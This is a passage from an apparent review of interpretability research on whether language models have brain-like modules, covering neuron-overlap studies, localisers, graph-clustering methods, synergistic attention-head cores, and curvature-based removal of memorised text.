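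Neurons for all four domains sit side by side in the middle and later layers, rather than in separate regions like those in the brain. Only the language neurons also appear in substantial numbers in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that early language processing prepares the input for later reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not trace any information passing from one group to another.

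### What the controls rule out

The method might find four domains in any model, because the tasks themselves fall into four kinds. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which got 77 per cent of the language pairs right but at most 9 per cent of the pairs in any reasoning domain. It usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across them, but most of the difference came from language. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, which was at the edge of statistical significance.

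This is evidence that the datasets alone don't produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 small is about 200 times smaller than the smallest of the six models, and 0.1 per cent of its neurons is only about 37, so its overlap scores are bound to be noisy. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models, taken before it could do the reasoning tasks, would have been a better comparison.

Tasks in a domain also share vocabulary. To see whether that explained the result, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways and ran the same clustering on each measure. The clusters from the best measure, a sentence-embedding model called SBERT, matched the domains with a score of only 0.39. They also used a regression to predict neuron overlap from prompt similarity and whether two tasks belonged to the same domain. The domain effect was significant with all four measures,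 but it was smaller with SBERT (0.14 standard deviations) than with the three cruder measures (0.38 to 0.47). A better measure of meaning might reduce it further.

All four measures compare the prompts but don't control for differences in the answers. The attribution scores come from the last token before the answer, so some high-scoring neurons may help write numbers rather than do arithmetic, and others may just help write words for emotions. One way to test this would be to give every problem the answer choices A and B.

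The difference between domains was significant at every cutoff, but it shrank quickly as the sets of neurons grew. With the top 0.05 per cent of neurons, overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them. The ratio fell to 2.1 with the top 1 per cent and 1.4 with the top 5 per cent. Ablating the top 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores in other domains by 16.6 points. The separation that Han and colleagues found is therefore concentrated in a small share of the most influential neurons, and many of the less influential ones seem to be shared.

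Counterfactual ablation, the main method used, also can't detect that a model needs a neuron if the neuron's activation is the same on both versions of a problem. Zero and mean ablation don't have this problem, and in Qwen2.5-32B, ablating one domain's neurons with these methods also did little damage to other domains, at most 1.3 points. But they did far less damage within the same domain too. The loss in formal reasoning was 32.9 points with counterfactual ablation, 8.0 with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation. In physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points. Giving these neurons misleading values changes many answers, but the model can usually work without them.

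In one example of such damage in free writing, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare two rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes after they zeroed its language neurons, and it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong after they zeroed its physical reasoning neurons. To make the effect visible in a single answer, they had to zero the top 5 per cent of neurons, fifty times as many as in the main experiment.

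The study is narrow in other ways. All six models are dense, with no experts, and date from 2024 and early 2025. The analysis leaves out attention heads, which the domains might share. The models gave short answers without writing out their reasoning, and the analysis counted only problems that the model had solved. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have never scanned people's brains during many of these tasks, so the domain labels are partly hypotheses about the brain.

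### How much closely related tasks contribute

Some of the 46 tasks are very similar. Eight of the arithmetic tasks differ only in the operation, the number of operands, and whether the numbers appear as digits or words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two worked examples followed by a new scenario. High overlap between such similar tasks would be unsurprising, and would be only weak evidence that a whole domain shares neurons.

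The headline averages also depend heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and so supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average overlap within domains would be 11.4 per cent instead of 12.9, and the average accuracy loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Without formal reasoning, the figures would be 10.4 per cent and 14.3 points. The contrast with other domains remains, but the effect of ablation looks much smaller.

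Han and colleagues don't report an average without the closest relatives, but their domain averages allow a rough check. Suppose that, outside the groups listed below, tasks in a domain overlapped no more than they do with tasks from other domains. The pairs inside the groups would then have to account for all of the extra overlap. The last column gives the average overlap they would need:

| Domain | Closely related tasks | Pairs, out of all pairs in the domain | Average overlap needed |
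|---|---|---|---|
| Physical reasoning | Seven with the same template | 21 of 36 | 18% |
| Language | Five on grammatical agreement | 10 of 28 | 26% |
| Social reasoning | Two sets of three with a similar format | 6 of 36 | 37% |
| Formal reasoning | Nine on arithmetic and, separately, five on Python code | 46 of 190 | 49% |

An overlap of 18 per cent is plausible for tasks with the same template, so the "physical reasoning" neurons could largely be neurons for that template. The language result could likewise mostly reflect syntactic agreement. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) supports this reading, since it reports that different kinds of agreement share units, including in Russian and Chinese. A similar explanation is harder to believe for formal reasoning, because it would require an overlap of 49 per cent. Hanna and colleagues found an overlap of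 only 43 per cent between the circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task, though they measured edges rather than neurons. Arithmetic, logic and code therefore probably share more neurons than the overlap between closely related tasks can explain.

Evidence from other models suggests that a question's format affects which neurons a model uses. Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-response questions on the same subject matter in six mixture-of-experts models. New samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 per cent of their top neurons on average, while samples in different formats shared 35 per cent. An evaluator who wants to show that a model has a physics module should therefore test it with physics problems in several formats, and with problems from other subjects in those same formats.

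### Why Hanna and colleagues found no language region

Hanna and colleagues studied five base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their five formal tasks tested subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, word categories, and plurals of made-up words. Their functional tasks included keeping track of who has what, recalling capitals, and choosing a year later than a given one. They reasoned that if models had a language network like the brain's, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks.

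They found neither. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between two functional ones and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. When they clustered the tasks by overlap, the groups did not follow the split between formal and functional tasks. The functional circuits did not generally contain the formal ones, even though the functional tasks were written in English. Two further tasks without sentences, simple sums and copying a random token, still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal tasks.

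The results differed when they made one task's circuit do another task and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered, which they call cross-task faithfulness. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones. When a circuit from one group did a task from the other, the median was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Clustering on this measure put all five formal tasks together, and the division between formal and functional tasks became clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with individual neurons.

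Overlap counts every edge equally, while cross-task faithfulness gives more weight to edges that matter. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share ten edges have an overlap of 10/190, or about 5 per cent. Either circuit may do the other's task fairly well if those ten edges carry most of the signal for both tasks, but neither will if they carry very little. The published version concludes that formal tasks draw on a common set of mechanisms, though no single task has to use all of them. That conclusion is reasonable, but a score of 0.11 means that a formal circuit typically recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task.

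The two studies' measurements differ less than their conclusions. Han and colleagues call an overlap of 12.9 per cent substantial, while Hanna and colleagues call 15 per cent low. The measurements differ mainly in the comparison group, where Han and colleagues found 3 per cent and Hanna and colleagues found 11 per cent.

Much of that difference could come from the size of the sets. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1 per cent of neurons. Hanna and colleagues needed circuits that could do the task alone, which took between 0.7 and 3 per cent of all edges, and their neuron-level circuits were far larger. A complete mechanism includes many parts of modest importance, which tasks seem more likely to share. When Han and colleagues widened their sets to 5 per cent, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them fell to 1.4. In Hanna and colleagues' study, the ratio for formal tasks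 was also about 1.4 (0.15 to 0.11). The units differ, so the match may be partly luck, but one would expect larger sets to give a lower ratio.

The choice of tasks explains some of the remaining difference. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks concern agreement, compared with two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks. Hanna and colleagues' "functional" category also covers several of Han and colleagues' domains, so Han and colleagues would predict low overlap among functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues did find a coherent group of three functional tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects, with an average overlap of 0.27.

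Size may matter too. Han and colleagues' smallest model is three times as large as Hanna and colleagues' largest, and it was also trained to follow instructions. But among Han and colleagues' six models, the larger ones were not consistently more modular. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them was highest, at 5.9, in a 32-billion-parameter model, and was 4.3 in the largest model. Running both methods on one model with one set of tasks would answer most of these questions.

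### Localisers give mixed results for reasoning

Earlier evidence came from the localisers borrowed from brain imaging. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) found language-selective units in all 18 models they examined, and tested the effect of ablating them in ten. They give examples from five models. After losing the most language-selective 1 per cent of their units, all five continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish. After losing the same number of random units, four completed the sentence as usual and the fifth wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb".

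The same approach worked much less well for reasoning and theory of mind. To find an equivalent of the brain's multiple demand network, the researchers contrasted hard sums with easy ones. For theory of mind, they contrasted stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph or map. They found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and for theory of mind in four. They used only ten stories of each kind and one benchmark for each ability, and they tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

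AlKhamissi and colleagues also concluded that a model without its language units can't do any task posed in words, whereas Han and colleagues found that ablating language neurons hardly affected reasoning. Both can be right, because they use "language" for different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with made-up words to find whatever a model needs to read meaningful text, while Han and colleagues used contrasts like "key" and "keys", which identify what it needs to choose the right verb form. A model can make agreement mistakes and still solve a logic puzzle. Neither result shows that a language model can reason without processing language.

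A follow-up by some of the same researchers casts doubt on the localisers. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models of up to 90 billion parameters, five of which also handled images. Ablating the units that responded most did not do significantly more damage than ablating random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the units that responded least did more damage. Ablating units chosen by the mathematics localiser also harmed theory of mind performance more than ablating those chosen by the theory of mind localiser, on all three benchmarks. The earlier failures may therefore reflect a poor method of finding reasoning units, so they are weak evidence that such units don't exist.

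Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether language models use the same units for theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In humans, the two abilities use networks that overlap at least partly. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.68, and theory of mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than tests of general language ability did.

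The ablations used 20 models and 1,400 new localiser stories, covering false beliefs, economic games, moral intentions, and irony or deceit. Zeroing the theory of mind units lowered accuracy on both theory of mind and pragmatics tasks, and by more than zeroing the least responsive units did. The extra effect was small, at 0.06 of a total 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.07 of 0.30 on pragmatics. This suggests that zeroing the least responsive units would have caused roughly three quarters of the harm.

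The shared units may not be specifically social. Tsvilodub and colleagues could not show that ablating them harmed pragmatics more than general language ability, and ablation had a similar effect on entity tracking, such as remembering which box holds the apple. The localiser based on irony and deceit, the closest to pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. It is compatible with Han and colleagues' results, since pragmatics and theory of mind would both fall roughly under social reasoning. But it adds to the doubts about a social module, because the same units may handle any story with several people and objects to track.

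### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning-trained models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 46-task experiment on a mixture-of-experts model or on one trained to reason at length before answering. In the closest equivalent for mixture-of-experts models, Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output and took the top 6.25 per cent for each of several domains, including mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15 to 24 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

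This difference is clear, but Zhou and colleagues addressed an easier question. They took both samples for each domain from the same datasets, whereas Han and colleagues compared different tasks. A neuron can also contribute heavily to a layer's output without affecting the answer. Zhou and colleagues' domains are mostly subjects or kinds of text, so their results show that medical and mathematical text activate different neurons, but not that different kinds of reasoning do.

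Studies of whole experts point to finer or weaker divisions. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow operations. One expert in the model ERNIE helps complete phrases that follow "and", such as "boots and the like", while another handles legal and patent citations. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that most of the experts' apparent modularity disappeared in a pre-registered ablation test on Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts. This makes a router's preference for certain experts poor evidence of a module, but it doesn't rule out modular groups of neurons, because such a group could be spread over many experts.

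The evidence for reasoning-trained models is even more indirect. In three families of fully open mixture-of-experts models, Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons changed considerably during pre-training, when the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.84 to 0.94, and hardly at all during post-training, when it was above 0.99. Training a model to reason may therefore leave its existing groups of neurons largely in place. But a reasoning model reaches its answer over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it may combine arithmetic, physics and language at many of them. A method that examines only the last token before a short answer can't show whether the groups stay separate throughout that process.

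### From brains to a general law

Han and colleagues conclude that if brains and language models both divide language and reasoning in the same way, modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems, because the two came about through very different processes. Biologists reason similarly when a trait evolves independently in different species, as echolocation did in bats and whales, and treat this as evidence that the trait is a good solution.

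The argument depends on the two cases being independent, and they are only partly so. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains already have this organisation. People also write about arithmetic, feelings and falling objects in different kinds of text, so a model could pick up the division from its training data. The six models are not independent of each other either, since all are transformers trained to predict the next token, probably on much of the same text.

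The resemblance to the brain is also looser than it sounds. Han and colleagues did not compare their models with brain recordings. They showed that neuron overlap follows four categories taken from neuroscience, but did not test whether another set of categories would fit as well. The brain's language network responds about equally to syntax and word meaning, and works much the same way for speech and writing. It is not known whether the language neurons in these models share these properties. Some neuroscientists also dispute that the brain has such a self-contained language network.

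AlKhamissi and colleagues did use brain recordings, and their language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, though the advantage was clear only when a small share of the model's units was used. Mahowald and colleagues say that the correspondence is not one-to-one. A similarity score also needs demanding controls. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) uses a much harder comparison than random units. It compares models specialised for six cognitive domains with controls that include experts in typewriter restoration and models trained on pirate English.

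Even a perfect match wouldn't show whether modularity helps. Evidence for a general law would include finding that less modular models perform worse, or that models improve when they become more modular. Han and colleagues leave the relationship between modularity and performance to future work. They note that experts trained to match brain networks preserve reasoning performance, but this doesn't show that modularity improves it.

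### Interference and other explanations

One common explanation for modularity in the brain is that it saves energy. Neurons use a lot of energy, and a brain uses less if only a few are active at a time, which is easier when each kind of task has its own neurons. Training doesn't penalise transformers for having many active neurons, so Han and colleagues infer that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. That follows if their models really are specialised, though saving energy may still be an important cause of modularity in brains.

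Their own explanation is that separate neurons would protect against interference between different kinds of thinking. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to find a motive, and physics to decide whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons represented all of this at once, the signals could corrupt one another. Interference can also happen during learning. When arithmetic and social reasoning depend on the same neurons, an update that improves one may damage the other.

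The explanation is plausible, since neural networks have long been known to lose old skills at times when they learn new ones. But a network doesn't need separate neurons to protect skills from interference, because superposition lets it keep several features largely apart in the same neurons. Interference during learning is also worst when a network learns one task after another, whereas language models usually train on all kinds of text mixed together.

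A simpler explanation lies in the training data. A neuron that responds to numerals will mostly affect arithmetic, and one that responds to words for feelings will mostly affect social tasks, whether or not the two kinds of task would interfere with each other. In Béna and Goodman's toy networks, specialisation depended partly on whether the features of the environment were separable, which supports a version of this explanation. It also depended on how limited the network's resources were, which neither the data nor interference alone would explain.

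Other pressures favour sharing. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that a model may reuse one mechanism for several tasks because doing so is more compact. Training doesn't always find the compact solution, though, and one of Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice. A real model probably faces pressures in both directions, which would fit a pattern where the most influential neurons differ between tasks but many of the others are shared.

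These explanations lead to different predictions about training. If interference is the main cause, neurons should separate more when a model has to combine several kinds of reasoning in the same passage, and less when each kind appears in its own documents. If the training data are the main cause, the opposite should happen. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on each arrangement of the data, but Han and colleagues studied only models that had already been trained.

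## Dividing a whole network into groups without naming their functions first

Han and colleagues sorted their 46 tasks into four domains before they looked at any neurons. Their experiment could support or undermine those domains, but it was unlikely to reveal a division that cuts across them. For example, a model might handle short and long texts with different parts, and a list of tasks about grammar, sums and feelings would not show this. Researchers can instead treat the network as a graph, meaning a set of units with links of varying strength between them, and run an algorithm that sorts the units into groups. They investigate what each group does afterwards.

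### Scoring a division of a graph

A good division puts strongly linked units in the same group and leaves few links between groups. Newman and Girvan introduced the usual measure of this, the modularity score *Q*, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. It takes the share of links that lie inside groups and subtracts the share one would expect if every unit kept its number of links but they led to random places:

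*Q* = Σ [*L*(g)/*m* − (*K*(g)/2*m*)²], summed over all groups g

Here *m* is the number of links in the whole graph, *L*(g) is the number of links inside group g, and *K*(g) is the sum of the number of links each unit in g has. If links differ in strength, as in a neural network, all three quantities are sums of link strengths instead of counts.

For example, two triangles joined by one link form a graph with seven links, three inside each triangle and one between them. In each triangle, two corners have two links and the third has three, so *K* is 7 for each triangle. If each triangle is a group, *Q* = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or about 0.36. Moving one of the two joined corners into the other triangle's group lowers *Q* to 0.12, and putting all six corners in one group gives 0.

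Trying every division is impractical for all but tiny graphs, so algorithms search for one with a high *Q*. Newman and Girvan warned that these algorithms always return a division, even for random networks with no real groups. They found values of 0.3 to 0.7 in typical networks with community structure. But *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) points out that the highest achievable *Q* usually rises with the size of the network and can be very high in a random one, so a score is evidence of real groups only if it clearly exceeds the best score for random graphs of the same size.

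According to *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009), a network also typically has an exponential number of different high-scoring divisions, none clearly the best. In three metabolic networks, these divisions could differ even in what the largest modules contained.

### Why clusters of weights may not be modules

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, applied this approach to networks that classify images. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers by the absolute value of the weight between them. Instead of *Q* they used the normalised cut, which adds up the share of each group's link strength that leads outside the group. For the two triangles it is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29, and lower is better. They then shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the network again. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard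 collection of photographs, were more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A mid-sized network passed a similar test reliably only with particular training methods.

In one experiment, each input was a pair of handwritten digits side by side. Some networks had to add two unrelated digits, which they could process separately, while others saw two examples of the same digit. The networks that added unrelated digits were more clusterable relative to their shuffled copies. This suggests that separate processing can be detected in the weights, but the measure doesn't show what any cluster does.

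One reason a cluster of weights can fail to be a functional module is that two computations can use the same neurons but different weights. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to both add and multiply pairs of numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations, and found that the operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the first and last layers. When they kept only the weights for addition and asked for a product, a feed-forward network tended to add the numbers. An LSTM tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled. Sorting whole neurons into groups could miss both the separation of weights and the difference between the two networks.

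A network's wiring can also divide clearly into groups that don't perform different functions, as in Béna and Goodman's toy networks. The structural score for these networks is the same as Newman and Girvan's *Q* for two equal halves.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested the function of clusters, again in image networks. They deleted each cluster's neurons within a layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the losses from deleting 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. Deleting a real cluster was among the most damaging deletions more often than chance would predict, but in some networks the average cluster deletion did no more damage than the average random one. Both can be true if some clusters matter much more than random groups and others matter less.

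Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, extended the question to language models. They studied T5, which has no experts, and Switch Transformer, which has them. In T5, they used correlations between neurons to divide the neurons in each feed-forward block into 16 groups, without changing the model. They then scored every neuron on 576 small problems, such as telling two senses of a word apart, recognising false facts, or judging whether a film review was positive.

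In T5, 12 per cent of the groups contained an unusually high number of the best neurons for tasks like the film reviews, compared with 0.7 per cent of random groups. For word senses, the figures were 34 and 25 per cent. Random groups could look specialised because the same neurons were often good at many of the word-sense problems, so leaving out the comparison would have greatly overstated how specialised the groups were.

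In one test, Zhang and colleagues divided T5 into finer groups, 96 to a block, and added noise to about 3 per cent of them, chosen for their scores on four tasks. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30 per cent, to roughly the level of guessing. The damage extended to five tasks that hadn't been used to choose the groups, so these groups seem to support many tasks rather than one. During training, the ranking of groups by function settled after about 15 per cent of the steps, while the ranking of neurons took about 75 per cent. Averages settle sooner than their parts, but random groups also settled more slowly than the functional groups, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

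### Letting the data choose the groups

The 576 problems still came from the researchers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, went further by grouping neurons and texts at the same time. They ran varied instructions through three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded each neuron's average activation on each text. Their algorithm looks for *K* modules, each a set of neurons paired with a set of texts, that maximise:

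score = ξ × *B*

The first factor, ξ, is the average activation over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module, after adjusting for neurons that are always highly active. The second, *B*, is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. For a given total size, *B* is higher when the modules are closer in size: it is 100 for two modules of size 100, but only about 2 for modules of size 199 and 1. Without *B*, the algorithm could put nearly everything into one module. The algorithm begins with a rough grouping, moves each neuron to the module that raises the score most, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves.

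With *K* set to 10, Yu and colleagues' algorithm scored 25.2 on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 16.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. Only their algorithm was designed to maximise that score, so the gap is unsurprising. A fairer test measured how well the average activity of each module predicted the category of a new text. With 15 modules, a simple classifier was right 82.4 per cent of the time using their modules and 79.1 per cent using modules from k-means, a basic clustering method. The five methods did not include random grouping, so it is hard to know how much of that accuracy required modules at all.

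The modules look meaningful. Yu and colleagues used a language model to summarise the texts that activated each one, and modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared at every setting of *K*. When *K* rose from 10 to 20, the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. The researchers interpret this as a hierarchy, though the algorithm has to split something when it is set to find more modules. This evidence concerns which neurons are active together, not their effect on what the model writes.

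In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) found less modularity. They grouped whole weight matrices, such as one layer's attention projections, in Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. For each of 174 multiple-choice datasets, they pruned the weights that mattered least and recorded how much of each matrix remained. They used ChatGPT to list the skills each question required. Two matrices had a strong link if they mattered for the same skills, and Louvain, a standard algorithm, used these links to sort the matrices into communities.

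Each community had its own mixture of skills, which did not match familiar categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on chosen data. Training all the matrices worked best. Training only the community relevant to a set of skills changed the weights most, but did not clearly improve accuracy over training a random set of matrices of the same size.

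They conclude that skills are widely distributed. The experiment supports this for whole matrices, but one matrix serves thousands of neurons, so the experiment would miss small groups like those in the 46-task study. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn something new, which may not be where it already performs a skill.

### A core that combines information

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for units that combine information. Synergy has an exact meaning here. Suppose someone tosses two coins and writes down whether they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the note, but the two together determine it, so the information is synergistic. Two thermometers in one room give redundant information, because either would do. Information is unique if only one source has it. The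 total information that two sources provide about a target is the sum:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic

Ordinary information theory gives only three equations for these four unknowns, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of them. A common definition sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts the two sources provide separately. If one attention head provides 0.3 bits, another provides 0.2, and both together provide 0.6, redundancy is 0.2 bits and synergy is 0.3. If a different definition gave zero redundancy for these heads, synergy would be only 0.1 bits. Riedl and Rosas say no definition is best for every purpose.

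Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave models 60 prompts, from grammar corrections to imaginary sports on Mars, and recorded the size of each attention head's output at each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they measured how much information the two sizes gave about the sizes at the next token, and how much of it remained synergistic or redundant from one token to the next. They then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

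In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, synergy was highest in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated the early and late ones. The same pattern appeared among the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer's design alone doesn't produce it.

Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads harmed performance on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding it to random heads. Noise in redundant heads did the least harm. In a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, reinforcement learning worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5.0), with five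 runs of each. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These results favour integration over separation. A module's own activity should reveal most of what it does, but synergistic information is by definition missing from any single head. When the researchers weighted a graph's links by synergy, short paths connected heads across the network, whereas the graph weighted by redundancy divided more cleanly into groups. The ablation shows that the core matters, but it doesn't identify one ability that fails while others survive. A model could still have specialised neurons within or around such a core, since the analysis of most models left out the feed-forward blocks.

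The evidence has important gaps. The size of a head's output measures how strongly the head writes to the residual stream, not what it writes. The method also examines only pairs of heads, as Riedl and Rosas note (Rosas worked on both papers), so it can't detect information that requires three or more. And the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, so comparing them with heads from anywhere in the model doesn't separate the effect of synergy from that of depth.

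In *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. They used almost the same measure, so their study replicates the result but doesn't independently check the measure. They also report that ablating the synergistic heads made performance collapse by "up to 400 percent", but they don't explain what this figure measures, and it can't be a fall in accuracy.

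### Where the method decides the answer

Studies using different methods find that training creates organisation that random weights lack, and that much of this organisation follows depth. Yu and colleagues found neurons for information retrieval mostly in the lower layers and those for mathematics and code in deeper ones, which is consistent with middle layers combining what earlier layers have extracted. Bhandari and colleagues found no clear benefit in choosing particular parts to fine-tune, which agrees with the supervised result from Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues.

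The number and sharpness of the groups are much less certain, because each method settles part of that in advance:

| Study | Units | Basis for grouping | Settled in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues | Neurons or channels in image networks | Size of the weights between them | 12 groups |
| Zhang and colleagues | Neurons in T5 | Correlations between neurons | 16 groups per block |
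| Yu and colleagues | Neurons in all layers | High activation on the same texts | 5 to 20 groups, no neuron in two |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Whole weight matrices | Importance for the same skills | List of skills |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Attention heads or experts | Synergy and redundancy in pairs | Definition of redundancy |

Yu and colleagues assign each neuron to only one module, so their modules can't overlap even if superposition gives many neurons several functions. They adopted this rule to simplify the problem, and suggest looking for each neuron's other modules afterwards. Their "decoupled" modules and Bhandari and colleagues' distributed skills may therefore describe the same kind of model.

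### How to test a grouping

A real grouping should be stable. The simplest check is to rerun the algorithm from different random starting points and on different samples of text, then measure the agreement with the adjusted Rand index. Filan and colleagues found clustering less stable in their largest networks and had to use 100 random starts instead of 10. A harder check is to retrain the model from a different random seed and compare the groupings. *Assessing the consistency of community structure in complex networks* (2011) offers a way to compare groupings across networks with a similar structure, such as different people's brain networks. Brain regions correspond from person to person, but neuron 500 in one trained model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in another, so researchers would have to match groups by what they do, for example by which tasks suffer when each group is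 disabled.

Researchers should also be able to use the groups to predict new results. After finding a "programming" module in one collection of texts, a researcher could write down which unseen tasks the model should fail without the module and which it should still complete, then run the ablation. These tasks should vary subject and format separately, since the module may handle indented text in general rather than programming.

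The best template for the ablation itself is Hod and colleagues' comparison with random groups of equal size from the same layers. With 19 random groups, a real group has a one in 20 chance of ranking first by luck, so a study that tests many modules needs more random groups or a way to combine the results, as theirs had. In a language model, the random groups should also have levels of activation similar to the real group's, as with localisers. For the synergistic core, the equivalent test would disable the most synergistic heads in the middle layers and compare the damage with that from disabling the same number of less synergistic heads in those layers.

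## Separating stored knowledge from reasoning

Soar and ACT-R store facts separately from the rules that act on them. A plain transformer has no separate store for facts. The weights that help it complete "The capital of Australia is" may also help it write code or check an argument. Researchers have tried to separate knowledge from reasoning either by looking for a division that already exists in a trained model's weights or by building a memory into the model and testing what ends up there.

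### Facts in ordinary weights

Researchers first looked for where models store individual facts. Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that feed-forward blocks work like a memory, in which the pattern that activates a neuron is the key and the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream is the value. In 2022, Dai and colleagues described "knowledge neurons", whose activity affected whether a model produced a particular fact. The same year, Meng and colleagues changed one weight matrix so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and their next method could rewrite thousands of facts. These edits did not prove that the changed weights had stored the original facts. Hase and colleagues reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer where patching seemed to locate a fact was a poor guide to which layer to edit.

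Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for a broader division, between weights that a model uses for many inputs and weights that it uses for only a few. They measured the curvature of the loss, the number that training reduces, which is high when the model gives the right next token a low probability. The loss is sharply curved in a direction if it rises steeply when the weights move slightly in that direction, which means the model depends on that direction.

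Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised passage is very sharply curved. Averaged over many passages, however, the loss is flatter along directions that matter to only one passage than along directions they all share. Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 passages. Each passage depends slightly on one shared direction, with a curvature of 1, and heavily on a direction of its own, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is then 1 along the shared direction and only 0.1 along each private one. Deleting the directions that are flat on average should therefore remove memorised passages and leave shared mechanisms in place.

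To find those directions, Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC, which rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple terms and estimates the curvature of each:

*W* = Σᵢⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ · *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, with curvature(*i*, *j*) ≈ λᵢμⱼ

Each term reads one input direction, *v*ⱼ, and writes to one output direction, *u*ᵢ, with strength *C*ᵢⱼ. The value of μⱼ is high if inputs are often large along *v*ⱼ, and λᵢ is high if the loss is often sensitive to changes along *u*ᵢ. The researchers kept the highest-curvature terms that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this in three of the later layers of OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public training data.

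Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9 per cent of a set of passages that it had memorised. Afterwards it could recite 3.4 per cent. For a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A rival method that trains on examples of what to forget left 60 per cent of the quotations intact. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
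|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

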